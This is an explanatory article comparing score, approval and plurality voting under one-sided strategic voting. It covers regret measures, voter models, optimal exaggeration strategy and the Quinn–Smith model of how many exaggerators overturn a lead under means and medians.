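# Score voting against approval and plurality when one side votes strategically: how the comparison depends on correlated preferences

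## How do plurality, approval and score voting work, and how are they compared?

Score voting, also called range voting, elects one winner from several candidates. Each voter gives every candidate a number on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 10, and the candidate with the highest total wins. It is a rated method, so a ballot can show how strongly a voter feels, whereas a ranked ballot shows only the order of the voter's preferences. Academics were late to study rated methods. *A voting theory primer for rationalists* dates their rise to the reinvention of approval voting around 1980 and of score voting around 2000, although Greece had used approval voting in elections from about 1860.

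Score voting is attractive because a mild preference can count for less than a strong one. The standing objection is that voters don't have to report mild preferences as mild. Someone who slightly prefers one leading candidate to another can score them 10 and 0, which affects the result more than the 7 and 5 given by an honest voter with the same preference. If only one side exaggerates like this, the honest side may lose an election it would otherwise have won. Score voting might then do worse than simpler rules with coarser ballots, such as plurality and approval voting.

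### The three rules

In plurality voting, each voter names one candidate, and the candidate with the most votes wins. In approval voting, each voter marks as many candidates as they like, and the candidate with the most marks wins.

Warren Smith's *Range voting* (2000) describes plurality, approval and score voting in a single form. Each ballot is a list of numbers, one per candidate, and the candidate with the largest total wins. The rules differ only in which lists a voter may submit. On a scale from 0 to 1, a plurality ballot gives one candidate a 1 and the rest 0, an approval ballot gives each candidate either 0 or 1, and a score ballot gives each candidate any number from 0 to 1. With three candidates, there are 3 possible plurality ballots and 8 approval ballots, two of which (approve everyone, approve no one) cannot affect who wins. If scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, there are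 11³ = 1,331 possible score ballots.

Approval voting is score voting with two grades. *The Case for Utilitarian Voting* (Hillinger, 2005) treats approval voting (0, 1), "evaluative voting" (−1, 0, 1) and range voting as one family with different scales. Every plurality ballot is a legal approval ballot, and every approval ballot becomes a legal score ballot once each 1 is rewritten as 10. A score voter can therefore do anything an approval voter can. If score voting does worse than approval voting, the cause must be that some voters use the middle of the scale while others avoid it.

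### One electorate, three winners

A voter's *utility* for a candidate is a number for how good that candidate's victory would be for that voter. Take 100 voters in three groups, with these utilities for candidates X, Y and Z:

| Voters | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| 35 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| 25 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Total utility | 610 | 400 | 460 |

X has the highest total and is the *utilitarian winner*. If everyone votes honestly, each voter names a favourite in the plurality election and writes down the numbers in the table in the score election. Honest approval voting needs a cut-off, and Smith uses the voter's average utility over all the candidates, so each voter approves every candidate above that average. The 40 voters in the top row have an average of 4.67, so they approve only Y. The 35 have an average of 5.33 and approve X and Z. The last 25 approve only Z.

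| Rule | X | Y | Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 35 | 40 | 25 | Y |
| Approval | 35 | 40 | 60 | Z |
| Score | 610 | 400 | 460 | X |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* notes that such cases are easy to construct. Y wins the plurality count because the other 60 voters split between X and Z. Z wins the approval count because the 35 supporters of X approve Z, whose utility to them is 6, while the other 65 voters do not approve X, whose utility to them is 4.

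The approval result depends on the cut-off, though. In *STAR Voting, equality of voice, and voter satisfaction*, Wolk, Quinn and Ogren (2023) set a stricter honest cut-off, 40% of the way up from the average candidate to the favourite. With that cut-off, every voter here approves only one candidate, and Y wins. If instead everyone approves all but their least liked candidate, X wins with 100 marks. "Honest approval voting" can mean different behaviours, so any comparison with score voting depends on which cut-off the analyst picks.

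### Honest ballots, strategic ballots and one-sided strategy

An *honest ballot* depends only on the voter's own utilities. A *strategic ballot* also depends on who is likely to win, and the voter chooses it to get the best result.

Utilities need not fit the printed scale, so an honest score voter has to convert them. The usual assumption is a *normalised ballot*: the favourite gets the top score, the least liked candidate gets the bottom score, and the others fall in between in proportion. On a 0–10 scale,

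score = 10 × (utility − lowest utility) / (highest utility − lowest utility).

Utilities of 3, 5 and 4 become scores of 0, 10 and 5. Smith calls this "scaled utility voting" and points out that without fixed limits, a single dishonest voter could decide the election by claiming an enormous utility for some candidate. But a normalised ballot leaves out how much the voter has at stake overall. Smith notes that if the gap between best and worst were the same for every voter, honest normalised ballots would always elect the utilitarian winner. In the electorate above, the gap is 10 for every voter, so score voting elects that winner.

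Strategic voters look first at the *frontrunners*, the two candidates with a real chance of winning. These are A, who would win if everyone voted honestly, and B, the runner-up. Under plurality, a strategic voter votes for whichever of A and B they prefer, even if their favourite is somebody else. Under approval voting, they approve that candidate and not the other frontrunner. Under score voting, they give that candidate the top score and the other frontrunner the bottom score, because only the gap between those two is likely to matter.

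*One-sided strategy* means that the supporters of one frontrunner, usually B, vote strategically while the other side votes honestly. In the score election above, X is A and Z is B. If the 25 voters who prefer Z to X cut X's score from 4 to 0, X's total falls from 610 to 510, which still beats Z's 460. The tactic would have changed the winner in a close enough race or with a large enough faction. The Center for Election Science, an American voting-reform group, considers pure one-sided strategy unlikely in practice, since A's supporters would probably retaliate once they saw it coming. It simulates the case anyway, reasoning that B's supporters are more likely to try the tactic when it has a better chance of success.

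Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that if a voting rule doesn't use chance, allows three or more candidates to win, and doesn't let one voter dictate the result, then some voter's best ballot depends on how the others vote. No reasonable rule removes strategy, so we need to compare how much harm it does under each rule.

### Measuring the harm

Most of the measures start from total utility. *Bayesian regret* is the average utility lost by not electing the utilitarian winner. *Bayesian Regret for dummies* sets out the procedure. A computer program gives every artificial voter a utility for every candidate. The voters cast ballots, honest or strategic, and the rule picks a winner. The program subtracts the winner's total utility from the highest total that any candidate has, then repeats the whole exercise many times and averages the differences:

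regret(rule) = average of [highest total utility − total utility of the rule's winner].

The analyst can vary the number of voters and candidates, how utilities are assigned, the mix of honest and strategic voters, and how well voters know their own interests. The idea predates the large simulations. Smith traces it through a 1983 study by Robert Bordley to the economist John Harsanyi in 1955, and Merrill (1984) used a similar measure of social utility in *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems*.

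Regret comes in arbitrary units, so a figure of 0.4 means little on its own. *Voter Satisfaction Efficiency* (VSE) repairs this by using a randomly chosen winner as the reference point:

VSE(rule) = 1 − regret(rule) / regret(random winner).

A rule that always elects the utilitarian winner has a VSE of 100%, and drawing lots has a VSE of 0%. For 5 candidates and 20 voters with random utilities, *Bayesian Regret for dummies* lists a regret of 0.48628 for honest plurality and 1.50218 for a random winner. The ratio is 0.324, so the VSE of honest plurality is 67.6%. When utilities depend on two political issues instead, the regret of honest plurality falls to 0.37884, but the regret of a random winner falls to 1.00462, so the VSE is lower, at 62.3%. Regrets from different simulated electorates therefore cannot be compared without this conversion.

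A single election can give very different figures, so a voting rule can only be judged by its average over many elections. In the three-group electorate, a randomly chosen winner has an average total of 490, which is a regret of 120. Approval voting has a regret of 150 and plurality 210, so both do worse there than choosing at random.

Lehtinen (2008) defines a simpler measure, *utilitarian efficiency*, as the percentage of simulated elections in which the utilitarian winner is elected. It ignores the size of the loss when another candidate wins, so electing Z (a loss of 150) and electing Y (a loss of 210) each count as one failure. A rule that fails more often than another, but less badly, can therefore score lower on utilitarian efficiency and higher on VSE.

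### Can one voter's utility be added to another's?

All three measures add up utilities across people, which assumes that a unit of utility is worth the same for every voter. Suppose the 40 supporters of Y have twice as much at stake as everyone else, so that their utilities are 8 for X, 20 for Y and 0 for Z. Their normalised ballots stay the same, so score voting still elects X. But total utility is now 770 for X and 800 for Y, which makes Y the utilitarian winner even though 60 of the 100 voters prefer X to Y.

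Many economists and voting theorists deny that "twice as much at stake" has a usable meaning here. Kenneth Arrow, who founded modern social choice theory, wrote that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* connects with neoclassical economics. *A welfarist critique of social choice theory* (Lehtinen 2015) collects later objections. Roger Myerson observed that nobody can choose between being one person in one situation and being a different person in another, so no choice can reveal how the two people's utilities compare. Mathias Risse objects that rules asking for finer information make comparisons between people more doubtful and are easier to manipulate. Dan Felsenthal rejects score voting partly because it can pass over the *Condorcet winner*, the candidate who would beat each of the others in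 a two-way race. By that standard, X remains the right choice however much Y's supporters care.

Arrow's example uses normalised ballots, on which each voter gives their favourite candidate 1 and their least favourite 0. Two voters give P a score of 1, Q 0.9 and R 0. A third gives Q 1, P 0.5 and R 0. Q wins by 2.8 to 2.5. If R is removed, each voter rescales the remaining two scores to 1 and 0, and P wins by 2 to 1. Arrow thought it absurd that removing a loser should change the winner. Lehtinen replies that Arrow confused how voters feel with what they can express on their ballots. After R is removed, the first two voters still like Q nearly as much as P but can no longer express this, and Q is still the better choice for the three voters together.

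Lehtinen's wider defence is that comparisons between people are part of the list of utilities, not the voting rule. If an analyst tests every rule on the same list, the comparison is the same for all of them. That is a good defence for simulations, where the analyst stipulates the utilities, but it doesn't help establish whether two real factions have equal stakes, and a VSE figure is only as reliable as its assumption about those stakes. Using the measure doesn't require being a utilitarian about everything. The Center for Election Science asks readers to grant only that more satisfaction is better than less, other things being equal, and that satisfying many people is better than satisfying a few.

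### Four things that "correlation" can mean

Utilities determine both how people vote and which result counts as best, so much of the comparison between voting methods depends on how the utilities are related. The utilities form a table with a row for each voter and a column for each candidate. Claims about "correlated preferences" can refer to any of four patterns in this table.

- **Similar candidates are liked by the same voters.** Two columns rise and fall together: whoever gives a high utility to one left-wing candidate tends to give a high utility to the other.
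- **Voters agree with one another.** Two rows look alike. The agreement may stop at the edge of a faction, so that voters agree closely with their own side and hardly at all with the other.
- **Strength of feeling differs between factions.** The supporters of one candidate have larger gaps in their rows than the supporters of another, as when Y's voters had twice as much at stake. Lehtinen (2007), in *The Welfare Consequences of Strategic Voting in Two Commonly Used Parliamentary Agendas*, found that strategic voting raised welfare particularly when intensity of preference went with voter type in this way.
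- **All voters value a common quality.** Each utility is the sum of a part that belongs to the candidate, such as competence, and a part that belongs to the particular voter. A competent candidate then gains in every row, including the rows of political opponents.

These patterns can occur separately, and there is no reason to expect them to push the comparison between the rules in the same direction.

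A *voter model* is the statistical recipe for filling in the table. The simplest is *impartial culture*, in which the analyst draws every entry independently, so the four patterns appear only by chance. It has no settings to tamper with, but it makes nearly every large election almost a tie, because the candidates' average utilities move closer together as the electorate grows. Among 10,000 voters, the typical gap between two candidates' averages is about 1.4% of the spread in one voter's utilities (the square root of 2/10,000). A small group of exaggerators can tip an election that close. The Center for Election Science reports a related criticism by Michel Regenwetter, that a voting method can't show it finds the best candidate when all candidates are fundamentally of the same quality.

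In a *spatial model*, voters and candidates have positions on one or more issues, and a voter's utility for a candidate falls with the distance between them. A voter's distances to two candidates can differ by no more than the distance between those candidates, so similar candidates appeal to the same voters. For the same reason, voters with similar positions have similar preferences. Candidates near the centre do better than those at the edge. Wolk and colleagues think that impartial culture yields too many *Condorcet cycles*, in which majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and that the common spatial model, with positions drawn from a normal distribution, yields too few.

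Smith's simulations connect the two models. Each voter and candidate has a stance on every issue, and a voter's utility from a candidate depends on how well their stances match, plus random noise. With no issues, only the noise remains, so utilities are independent. With a few issues, they are correlated. As the number of issues grows, they approach independence again, because agreement on one issue becomes a weaker predictor of total utility.

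Neither impartial culture nor the plain spatial model builds in a faction with stronger feelings than another, or a candidate with a quality that every voter values. Analysts who want either feature have to add it. The Center for Election Science adds differences in strength of feeling with a more elaborate spatial model, which sorts voters into clusters and sets separately for each cluster how much its voters care about a set of issues.

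## Why does a strategic voter use only the ends of the scale?

One ballot changes the result only if two candidates would be nearly tied for first place without it. This is very unlikely in a large electorate, but a strategic voter can ignore every other case and choose the ballot that does the most good in a near-tie. In a large election, that ballot gives every candidate with a real chance of winning either the top or the bottom score.

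### What one more point is worth

Suppose X is a few points behind Y before the last voter adds a ballot. Scores of 7 for X and 0 for Y put X ahead if the gap is less than 7 points, and scores of 10 and 0 put X ahead if the gap is less than 10. When many people vote, a gap of 9 points is about as likely as a gap of 2. Each extra point of difference between the two scores therefore adds about the same small chance of changing the winner.

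What the voter gains from the change is the difference in utility between the two candidates. Adding up over all pairs of candidates gives the expected value of a ballot:

value = sum over pairs i, j of tᵢⱼ × (uᵢ − uⱼ) × (sᵢ − sⱼ),

where tᵢⱼ is the chance of a near-tie between candidates i and j, u is the voter's utility and s is the score. Grouping the terms by candidate turns this into

value = sum over candidates i of sᵢ × cᵢ, with cᵢ = sum over rivals j of tᵢⱼ × (uᵢ − uⱼ).

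The number cᵢ is what one more point for candidate i is worth to the voter. It doesn't depend on any of the scores, so the tenth point is worth as much as the first. If cᵢ is positive, the voter should give the maximum score. If it is negative, the best score is 0. If it is zero, every score does equally well, so the voter loses nothing by using an end of the scale.

For the voter's favourite, no term in cᵢ is negative, so giving the top score is safe, unlike a plurality vote for a favourite who can't win. For the least liked candidate, no term is positive, so giving the bottom score is safe too. With three candidates, the voter only has to decide how to score the middle one.

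A voter with utilities of 10 for X, 6 for Y and 0 for Z has the normalised ballot (10, 6, 0). The table compares two situations for this voter. The percentages are the chances of each near-tie, given that one occurs.

| | Y against Z is the likeliest race | X against Y is the likeliest race |
|---|---|---|
| Near-tie between X and Y | 20% | 70% |
| Near-tie between X and Z | 30% | 20% |
| Near-tie between Y and Z | 50% | 10% |
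| Worth of a point for X | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Worth of a point for Y | 2.2 | −2.2 |
| Worth of a point for Z | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| Value of the ballot (10, 10, 0) | **60** | 26 |
| Value of the ballot (10, 6, 0) | 51.2 | 34.8 |
| Value of the ballot (10, 0, 0) | 38 | **48** |

The honest ballot is second best in both situations. In the first, a point for Y gains the voter 0.5 × 6 = 3 through the race with Z and loses 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 through the race with X, a net gain of 2.2, so the voter should give Y 10. In the second, Y is mainly a threat to X, so the voter should give Y 0.

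Trying to minimize regret can also lead a voter to use only the ends of the scale. Suppose a voter wants to avoid regretting how they scored the top two finishers. In hindsight, the ideal ballot would have given the highest score to the one they prefer and the lowest score to the other. If regret is the total distance between the ideal scores and the actual ones, expected regret is linear in each score, as expected utility is. The voter minimizes it by giving a candidate the highest score if that candidate is more likely to be the preferred one of the top two than the less preferred one, and the lowest score otherwise.

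If we read the table's percentages as the chances of each pair being the top two, this rule gives the same ballots as before, but it ignores the size of the utility gaps. Suppose the voter's utility for Y is 9 and the chances are 50% for X and Y, 30% for X and Z, and 20% for Y and Z. A voter minimising this kind of regret gives Y a 0, because Y is more likely to face X, whom the voter prefers, than Z. A voter maximising expected utility gives Y a 10, because the race against Z matters more once each chance is multiplied by its utility gap (0.2 × 9 = 1.8, against 0.5 × 1 = 0.5).

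### When the result holds

The derivation assumes that three-way near-ties are rare enough to ignore and that a ballot's chance of breaking a tie between two candidates is proportional to the difference between the scores it gives them. Smith (2005), in *Strategy in Range Voting and COAF voting systems*, proved that under these conditions a ballot with only top and bottom scores is either the best possible or negligibly worse.

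Smith also reached the same conclusion for elections in which each candidate is far more likely to win than the next most likely. The voter can then score the candidates in order, starting with the likeliest winner. Each new candidate gets the top score if their utility to the voter exceeds the expected utility of the winner among those already scored, and the bottom score if not. Under a third theorem, a voter who knows how everyone else has voted should find their favorite among the candidates their ballot can still elect, give the top score to that candidate and everyone they like better, and give the bottom score to the rest. Smith considers the first two sets of conditions plausible in large elections but usually false in small ones.

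There is a simple way to find the cut-off if the chance of a near-tie between two candidates is proportional to the product of their chances of winning. The worth of a point for candidate i is then proportional to

Pᵢ × (uᵢ − expected utility of the winner),

where Pᵢ is the candidate's chance of winning. So, as Smith (2009), in *Range voting optimal strategy theorem*, proved, the voter should give the top score to every candidate they like better than the expected winner. An advocate of score voting, Shentrup (2008), in *Range Voting "threshhold strategy" made easy*, applied this rule to the Democratic presidential primary of that year. His scores were 8 for Obama, 1 for Edwards and 0 for Clinton, and he put their chances at 45%, 12% and 43%. The expected winner was worth 0.45 × 8 + 0.12 × 1 = 3.72, so he would have given full marks to Obama and to the four outsiders he rated at 5 or more,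 and nothing to Biden, whom he rated at 3.

If all the candidates are equally likely to win, the cut-off is the voter's average utility. Smith uses the same cut-off for honest approval ballots, so an "honest" approval voter of this kind casts the ballot that a strategic voter would cast without any information about the race. An honest score voter does not, which favors approval voting in any comparison of how much voters lose by voting honestly.

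Voters don't need to work out probabilities if the race has a clear leader. Laslier (2006), in *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate*, modelled an election in which each vote has a small, independent chance of going unrecorded. In that model, a strategic voter approves everyone they prefer to the expected winner, and approves the expected winner only if they prefer that candidate to the strongest challenger. A voter who approves one candidate under this rule also approves everyone they like better, so the ballot never reverses their preferences.

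Reversals can occur if the candidates' results are correlated. *Examples in which best Range Voting strategy is "dishonest" approval-style* describes a race between two liberals, L1 and L2, and two conservatives, C1 and C2. The two candidates in each pair appeal to the same voters, so they will finish almost level, but nobody knows which pair will be ahead. The important near-ties are therefore L1 against L2 and C1 against C2. A voter who ranks the candidates L1, L2, C1, C2 should give the top score to L1 and C1 and the bottom score to the other two, even though they prefer L2 to C1. This brings the voter about twice as much benefit as giving the top score to L1, L2 and C1.

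All the scores in this example are still at the ends of the scale. Reversals are also uncommon when there are few candidates. In a simulation with randomly generated voters, a strategy of comparing each candidate with the likelier winners never produced a misordered ballot with two or three candidates, but it did for 2.9% of voters with four candidates and 29.9% with ten.

### What happens when everyone votes this way

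So far, the voter has taken the chances of near-ties as given. But when many voters change their ballots, the totals change, and so do the likely near-ties. *Preference intensity representation* (Nuñez and Laslier, 2014) accounts for this by studying equilibria, in which all voters cast their best ballots given the likely near-ties, and those near-ties are consistent with the resulting totals. In its model of a large election, all voters agree on which near-ties are likely, candidates with higher expected totals are much more likely to be involved, and three-way ties are negligible.

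The theorem covers *additive* rules, which add up the points candidates receive, as plurality, approval and score voting do. A ballot is *extremal* if it doesn't give every candidate the same number of points and isn't a weighted average of other legal ballots. The ballot (10, 6, 0) is not extremal, because it is 60% of (10, 10, 0) plus 40% of (10, 0, 0).

Three candidates scored from 0 to 10 allow 1,331 different ballots. Eleven of these give every candidate the same score, and six are extremal, meaning they use both 0 and 10 and nothing in between. The other 1,314 are weighted averages of ballots from these two groups. Approval voting has the same six extremal ballots, with 1 in place of 10.

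Nuñez and Laslier proved that two additive rules with the same extremal ballots, apart from a change of scale, are *strategically equivalent* in large elections. Every equilibrium under one rule has a counterpart under the other, with the same likely winners and the same beliefs about near-ties. The proof starts from an equilibrium in which some group of voters casts a middle ballot such as (10, 6, 0) and removes that ballot in three steps:

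1. Because value is linear, (10, 6, 0) is worth 60% of the value of (10, 10, 0) plus 40% of the value of (10, 0, 0). If one of these were better than the other, it would also be better than (10, 6, 0), and the group would not be casting its best ballot. All three must therefore be equally good.
2. Let 60% of the group switch to (10, 10, 0) and 40% to (10, 0, 0). Y still gets an average of 6 points from the group, so no candidate's expected total changes.
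3. Since the totals are the same, the likely near-ties are the same, and no other voter has a reason to change their ballot.

Repeating these steps removes every middle ballot without changing who is likely to win. So when everyone is strategic, approval voting, a 0–10 scale and a 0–100 scale all have the same possible winners. The actual winner can still differ between them, because an election can have several equilibria and voters might settle on different ones.

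Plurality doesn't fit this equivalence, because a plurality voter cannot cast the extremal ballot (1, 1, 0). The same theorem pairs plurality with cumulative voting, in which each voter divides a fixed number of points among the candidates. A strategic voter gives all the points to one candidate. Under both rules, voters can settle on almost any two candidates as the frontrunners and then have no reason to support anyone else. Nuñez and Laslier showed that any candidate can win in some equilibrium, except one who would lose a two-way race to each of the others.

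### When a middle score is the best score

Linearity can fail in a small election, where one ballot is large compared with the voter's uncertainty about the totals. Smith gives an example on a scale from 0 to 1. A voter has utilities of 10 for X, 5 for Y and 0 for Z. The other ballots add up either to (1, 1.1, 1) or to (0, 1.1, 1.2), and the voter doesn't know which.

| Ballot | Winner if the others total (1, 1.1, 1) | Winner if the others total (0, 1.1, 1.2) | Average utility if both are equally likely |
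|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | X | Z | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0) | Y | Y | 5 |
| (1, 0.5, 0) | X | Y | 7.5 |

The middle score for Y is better than any extreme ballot because it is high enough for Y to beat Z in one case and low enough for X to beat Y in the other. Any score between 0.1 and 0.9 does the same, so the example supports using the middle of the scale more than it supports honest scoring. In another of his examples, there are two other voters, one predictable and one who votes at random. The voter's utilities are 1, 0.832 and 0. Scoring the middle candidate at either end of the scale gives an expected utility of about 0.836, an honest 0.83 gives 0.844, and the best score, about 0.58, gives 0.851.

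Nuñez and Laslier found the same effect in an equilibrium with seven voters and a scale of 0, 1 and 2. One voter chooses at random among three equally good ballots, so the others can't be sure of the totals. Two of the others have utilities of 6 for their favourite, 1 for their second choice and 0 for the third candidate. Giving the second choice a 1 brings each of them an expected utility of 1.11, while either a 0 or a 2 brings exactly 1. Still, according to *Overstating*, a larger set of grades doesn't significantly change which candidates can win, even in small electorates.

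The middle grade loses its advantage as three-way near-ties become rarer. Lomax and Smith's *Personal Utility vs Strategy Analysis of "Range-2" three-candidate election* lists every pattern of near-tie on the same three-grade scale, for a voter whose favourite is worth 20 and whose least liked candidate is worth 0. If each three-way pattern is as likely as each two-way pattern, their totals imply that the middle grade is best when the second choice is worth between about 14.5 and 15.4. If three-way patterns are a tenth as likely, the range shrinks to between 11.1 and 11.4. With no three-way near-ties, it shrinks to the single value 10, where all three grades are equally good.

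Poor information alone doesn't make a middle score the best choice in a large election. Suppose the voter in the first table considers the two situations equally likely. A point for Y is then worth zero on average, so all three ballots have an expected value of 43. The honest ballot only protects the voter from the worst outcome, which is casting the extreme ballot that suits the other situation.

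### How much influence does an honest ballot give up?

Critics of score voting see the middle of the scale as a trap for truthful voters. Shentrup quotes opponents who describe score voting as "trying to dupe the naive into casting weak votes". Anyone can see the tactic of avoiding the middle, since a 10 helps a candidate more than a 7 does.

He replies that the votes are not very weak, and that naive voters might do worse under approval voting, where they could misjudge the cut-off. He estimates that an honest score ballot is at least 91% as effective as a perfectly strategic one with three candidates, and at least 80% as effective with five.

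These figures are plausible if every pair of candidates is equally likely to be in a near-tie. If each utility is also drawn independently from a uniform distribution, the average value of a normalised honest ballot with three candidates is 20/21 of the average value of the best ballot, or 95%. With five candidates, the ratio is 56/65, or 86%. In the worst case with three candidates, the voter's second choice lies about 27% of the way up from worst to best, and the honest ballot still has 93% of the best ballot's value. Shentrup's percentages are, if anything, slightly low for these conditions. But an honest approval voter who uses the average utility as a cut-off gets 100%, because that ballot is the best one.

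Hoffman (1983), in *Relative efficiency of voting systems*, used the same kind of ratio to compare other rules, dividing the most a voter can expect to gain from a sincere ballot by the most they can expect to gain from any ballot. Among the single-stage rules compared, which included plurality but not score voting, sincere voters gave up the smallest share of their possible gain under approval voting. The ratio favours approval voting in one respect, because a voter can sincerely draw the line between approved and unapproved candidates in several places, and Hoffman used the best of those ballots, whereas a voter has only one sincere normalised score ballot.

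The high percentages don't apply to a race with two clear frontrunners. Only a near-tie between those two matters then, so a ballot's influence is proportional to the gap between the scores it gives them. On a 0–10 scale, a voter who honestly gives them 7 and 5 has 20% of the influence of one who gives them 10 and 0. Shentrup accepts that honesty can be a poor strategy for a voter who sees little difference between the frontrunners. He recommends exaggerating the difference between those two and scoring everyone else honestly.

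This compromise gives up almost no influence over who wins. *Range Voting, aka Score Voting* puts the chance that one ballot will decide whether a hopeless candidate wins at less than 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ in some cases, so even a slight pleasure in scoring that candidate honestly outweighs the expected gain from exaggerating. Strategic voters may therefore give minor candidates middle scores, which can affect how much support those candidates appear to have but not who wins.

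Strategic voters treat the frontrunners the same way under score and approval voting, so if the likely races are the same, the two rules can elect different winners only because some voters give a frontrunner a middle score. Shentrup (2013), in *Score Voting vs. Approval Voting*, counts these voters as an advantage of score voting. He argues that honest voters give other people more utility than they sacrifice themselves, so average satisfaction rises even if only one voter uses the middle scores. He expects some voters to use them to express themselves, just as roughly 10% of Green supporters voted for Ralph Nader in the 2000 US presidential election though he had virtually no chance of winning. His argument concerns the electorate as a whole, not the side that gives up influence by scoring honestly.

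## How many one-sided exaggerators does it take to change a score election?

In a race between two frontrunners, a strategic score ballot usually has more influence than an honest one, but exaggeration won't change the winner if the leader is too far ahead or too few of the runner-up's supporters exaggerate. Jameson Quinn, a voting theorist, suggested a simple model for finding how many exaggerators it takes. Smith solved it in April 2011, in *Median-based range voting is "twice as resistant"*.

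### The Quinn–Smith model

The model has two candidates, A and B, and a large number of voters. At first, each voter's honest score for each candidate is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, so half the voters prefer each candidate. To give A a lead, the model replaces each score x with 1 − x for a fraction P of B's supporters. A ballot with 0.9 for B and 0.6 for A becomes one with 0.1 for B and 0.4 for A. A then has (1 + P)/2 of the voters and B has (1 − P)/2. If P is 0.1, the split is 55 to 45.

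On both sides, honest voters give their preferred candidate 2/3 on average and the other candidate 1/3, a gap of 1/3. Now suppose a fraction F of B's supporters exaggerate, scoring B 1 and A 0, while all of A's supporters stay honest. Each exaggerator contributes a gap of 1. Smith's proof works out the full distribution of scores, but the average gaps are enough to find the winner:

- A's supporters put A ahead by (1 + P)/2 × 1/3.
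- B's supporters put B ahead by (1 − P)/2 × [(1 − F) × 1/3 + F × 1].

B wins if the second amount is larger. Multiplying both by 6 gives (1 − P)(1 + 2F) > 1 + P, which simplifies to

F > P/(1 − P).

With a 55–45 split, B wins if just over 11% of B's supporters exaggerate, which is 5% of all voters. With a 60–40 split, 25% of B's supporters must exaggerate, or 10% of all voters. If A leads by more than 3 to 1, A wins even if all of B's supporters exaggerate.

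The number of exaggerators needed is always half of A's lead in voters, the same number of A's supporters that B would need to win over in a plurality election. An average supporter of B who exaggerates adds 2/3 to B's margin, as much as B would gain if an average supporter of A switched to B.

Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, measure strategy in a similar way for rules that use rankings. They count how many extra honest copies of a voter's ballot would help that voter as much as the best dishonest ballot. In the worst case, this number is about half the electorate for plurality and the number of candidates minus two for the Borda count, which awards points by rank. In the Quinn–Smith model, exaggerating is worth two extra honest ballots of average strength. It is worth much more to a voter who barely prefers B. A voter whose honest scores are 0.51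 and 0.50 would need 99 extra copies to get the same effect.

It therefore matters which of B's supporters exaggerate. The model assumes they are all equally likely to, but Quinn objected that those with the strongest preferences might be more likely. Exaggerating changes these voters' scores the least. If they exaggerate first, the condition becomes F > (P/(1 − P))^(2/3), and overturning a 55–45 lead takes 23% of B's supporters instead of 11%. If those with the weakest preferences exaggerate first, it takes under 8%. The 3 to 1 limit is the same in each case because it assumes that all of B's supporters exaggerate.

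### The honest weight

The gap of 1/3 comes from the model's random scores, and other electorates will have different gaps. Let *w*, the *honest weight*, be the share of a full vote that A's honest supporters give A over B on average. If A has n_A supporters and B has n_B, all of whom exaggerate, B wins when

n_B > w × n_A.

If w is 1/3, A is safe with a lead of more than 3 to 1. If w is 0.8, a lead of more than 5 to 4 is enough. If w is 1, B can win only if it has more supporters than A.

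Honest weights can be very low. Darlington (2017), in *Why Condorcet Consistency is Essential*, placed 99 normally distributed voters on a left–right scale, with candidate A at the centre and candidate B half a standard deviation to the right. Each voter's honest score for a candidate was 3 minus the distance between them. 59 voters preferred A and 40 preferred B, but B won after the five voters furthest to the right exaggerated by giving B the highest score anyone had honestly given and A the lowest. The positions imply an honest weight of about 0.16.

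Darlington's later paper, *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018), moved the candidates closer together and used 999 voters. A led B by 551 to 448, and nine exaggerators were enough to elect B. The honest weight in this example is only about 0.07, because scores based on distance barely differ between candidates this close together.

### What the limits of the scale do

Without a highest and a lowest allowed score, one voter could overturn any lead. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) notes that a single voter can move an average by any amount. Smith's definition of range voting includes these limits, allowing only numbers between −1 and 1.

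Even with the limit, one voter can have much more influence than others. In another of Darlington's examples, 98 voters score A one point above B on a 0–99 scale, and one voter gives B 99 and A 0. B wins by one point. A hundredth voter who scored A two points above B would reverse the result, and B's only supporter could not counter this because they had already used the whole scale.

An exaggerator therefore has one full vote between A and B, as every voter does in a two-candidate plurality election. B has an advantage because A's supporters, who vote honestly, each use less than a full vote. If w × n_A is greater than n_B, A still beats B even if all of B's supporters exaggerate.

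### Means and medians

If everyone scores every candidate, the candidate with the highest total also has the highest mean. Some reformers would compare medians instead, because raising a score that is already above the median doesn't change the median. The best-known rule of this kind is majority judgment, which uses verbal grades. Its inventors, Balinski and Laraki, proved in *Majority Judgment vs. Majority Rule* (2017) that if A is ahead, a voter who prefers B may be able to raise B's median or lower A's, but not both. The voter can raise B's median only if their honest grade for B is below it. They graded A lower still, and A's median is at least as high as B's, so their grade for A is already below A's median and lowering it doesn't change that median.

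In Darlington's 99-voter example, 15 of B's 40 supporters could only raise B's median, 15 could only lower A's, and 10 could do neither. It took six exaggerators to change the winner when candidates were ranked by median score and five when they were ranked by mean score. In the 999-voter example, it took 14 and nine, respectively.

In the Quinn–Smith model, B wins by medians when

F > 2P/(1 − P),

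so it takes exactly twice as many exaggerators as under means. Smith derived this by solving quadratic equations for the two medians, but there is a shorter way. On each side, three quarters of honest voters score their preferred candidate above 0.5, and one quarter score the other candidate above 0.5. An exaggerator scores B above 0.5 and A below it. The percentages of voters who score A and B above 0.5 therefore add up to 100%, and the candidate with the larger percentage has the higher median. By this count, an honest voter contributes an average gap of 1/2 and an exaggerator a gap of 1. Replacing 1/3 with 1/2 in the earlier calculation gives Smith's result.

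| Honest split between A and B | B's supporters who must exaggerate, by means | B's supporters who must exaggerate, by medians |
|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 2% | 4% |
| 55–45 | 11% | 22% |
| 60–40 | 25% | 50% |
| 70–30 | 67% | A always wins |
| 80–20 | A always wins | A always wins |

Smith had earlier judged medians less favourably in *On Balinski & Laraki's "majority judgment" median-based range-like voting scheme*. That analysis covered only an exact honest tie, P = 0, where any exaggeration elects B under both rules, so Smith compared how far the scores moved. If more than about 46% of B's supporters exaggerate, the medians move further than the means. If all of them do, A's median falls to 0 and B's rises to 1, while the means reach only 1/3 and 2/3. The later result is more relevant for predicting who wins, because it covers every race in which A has an honest lead.

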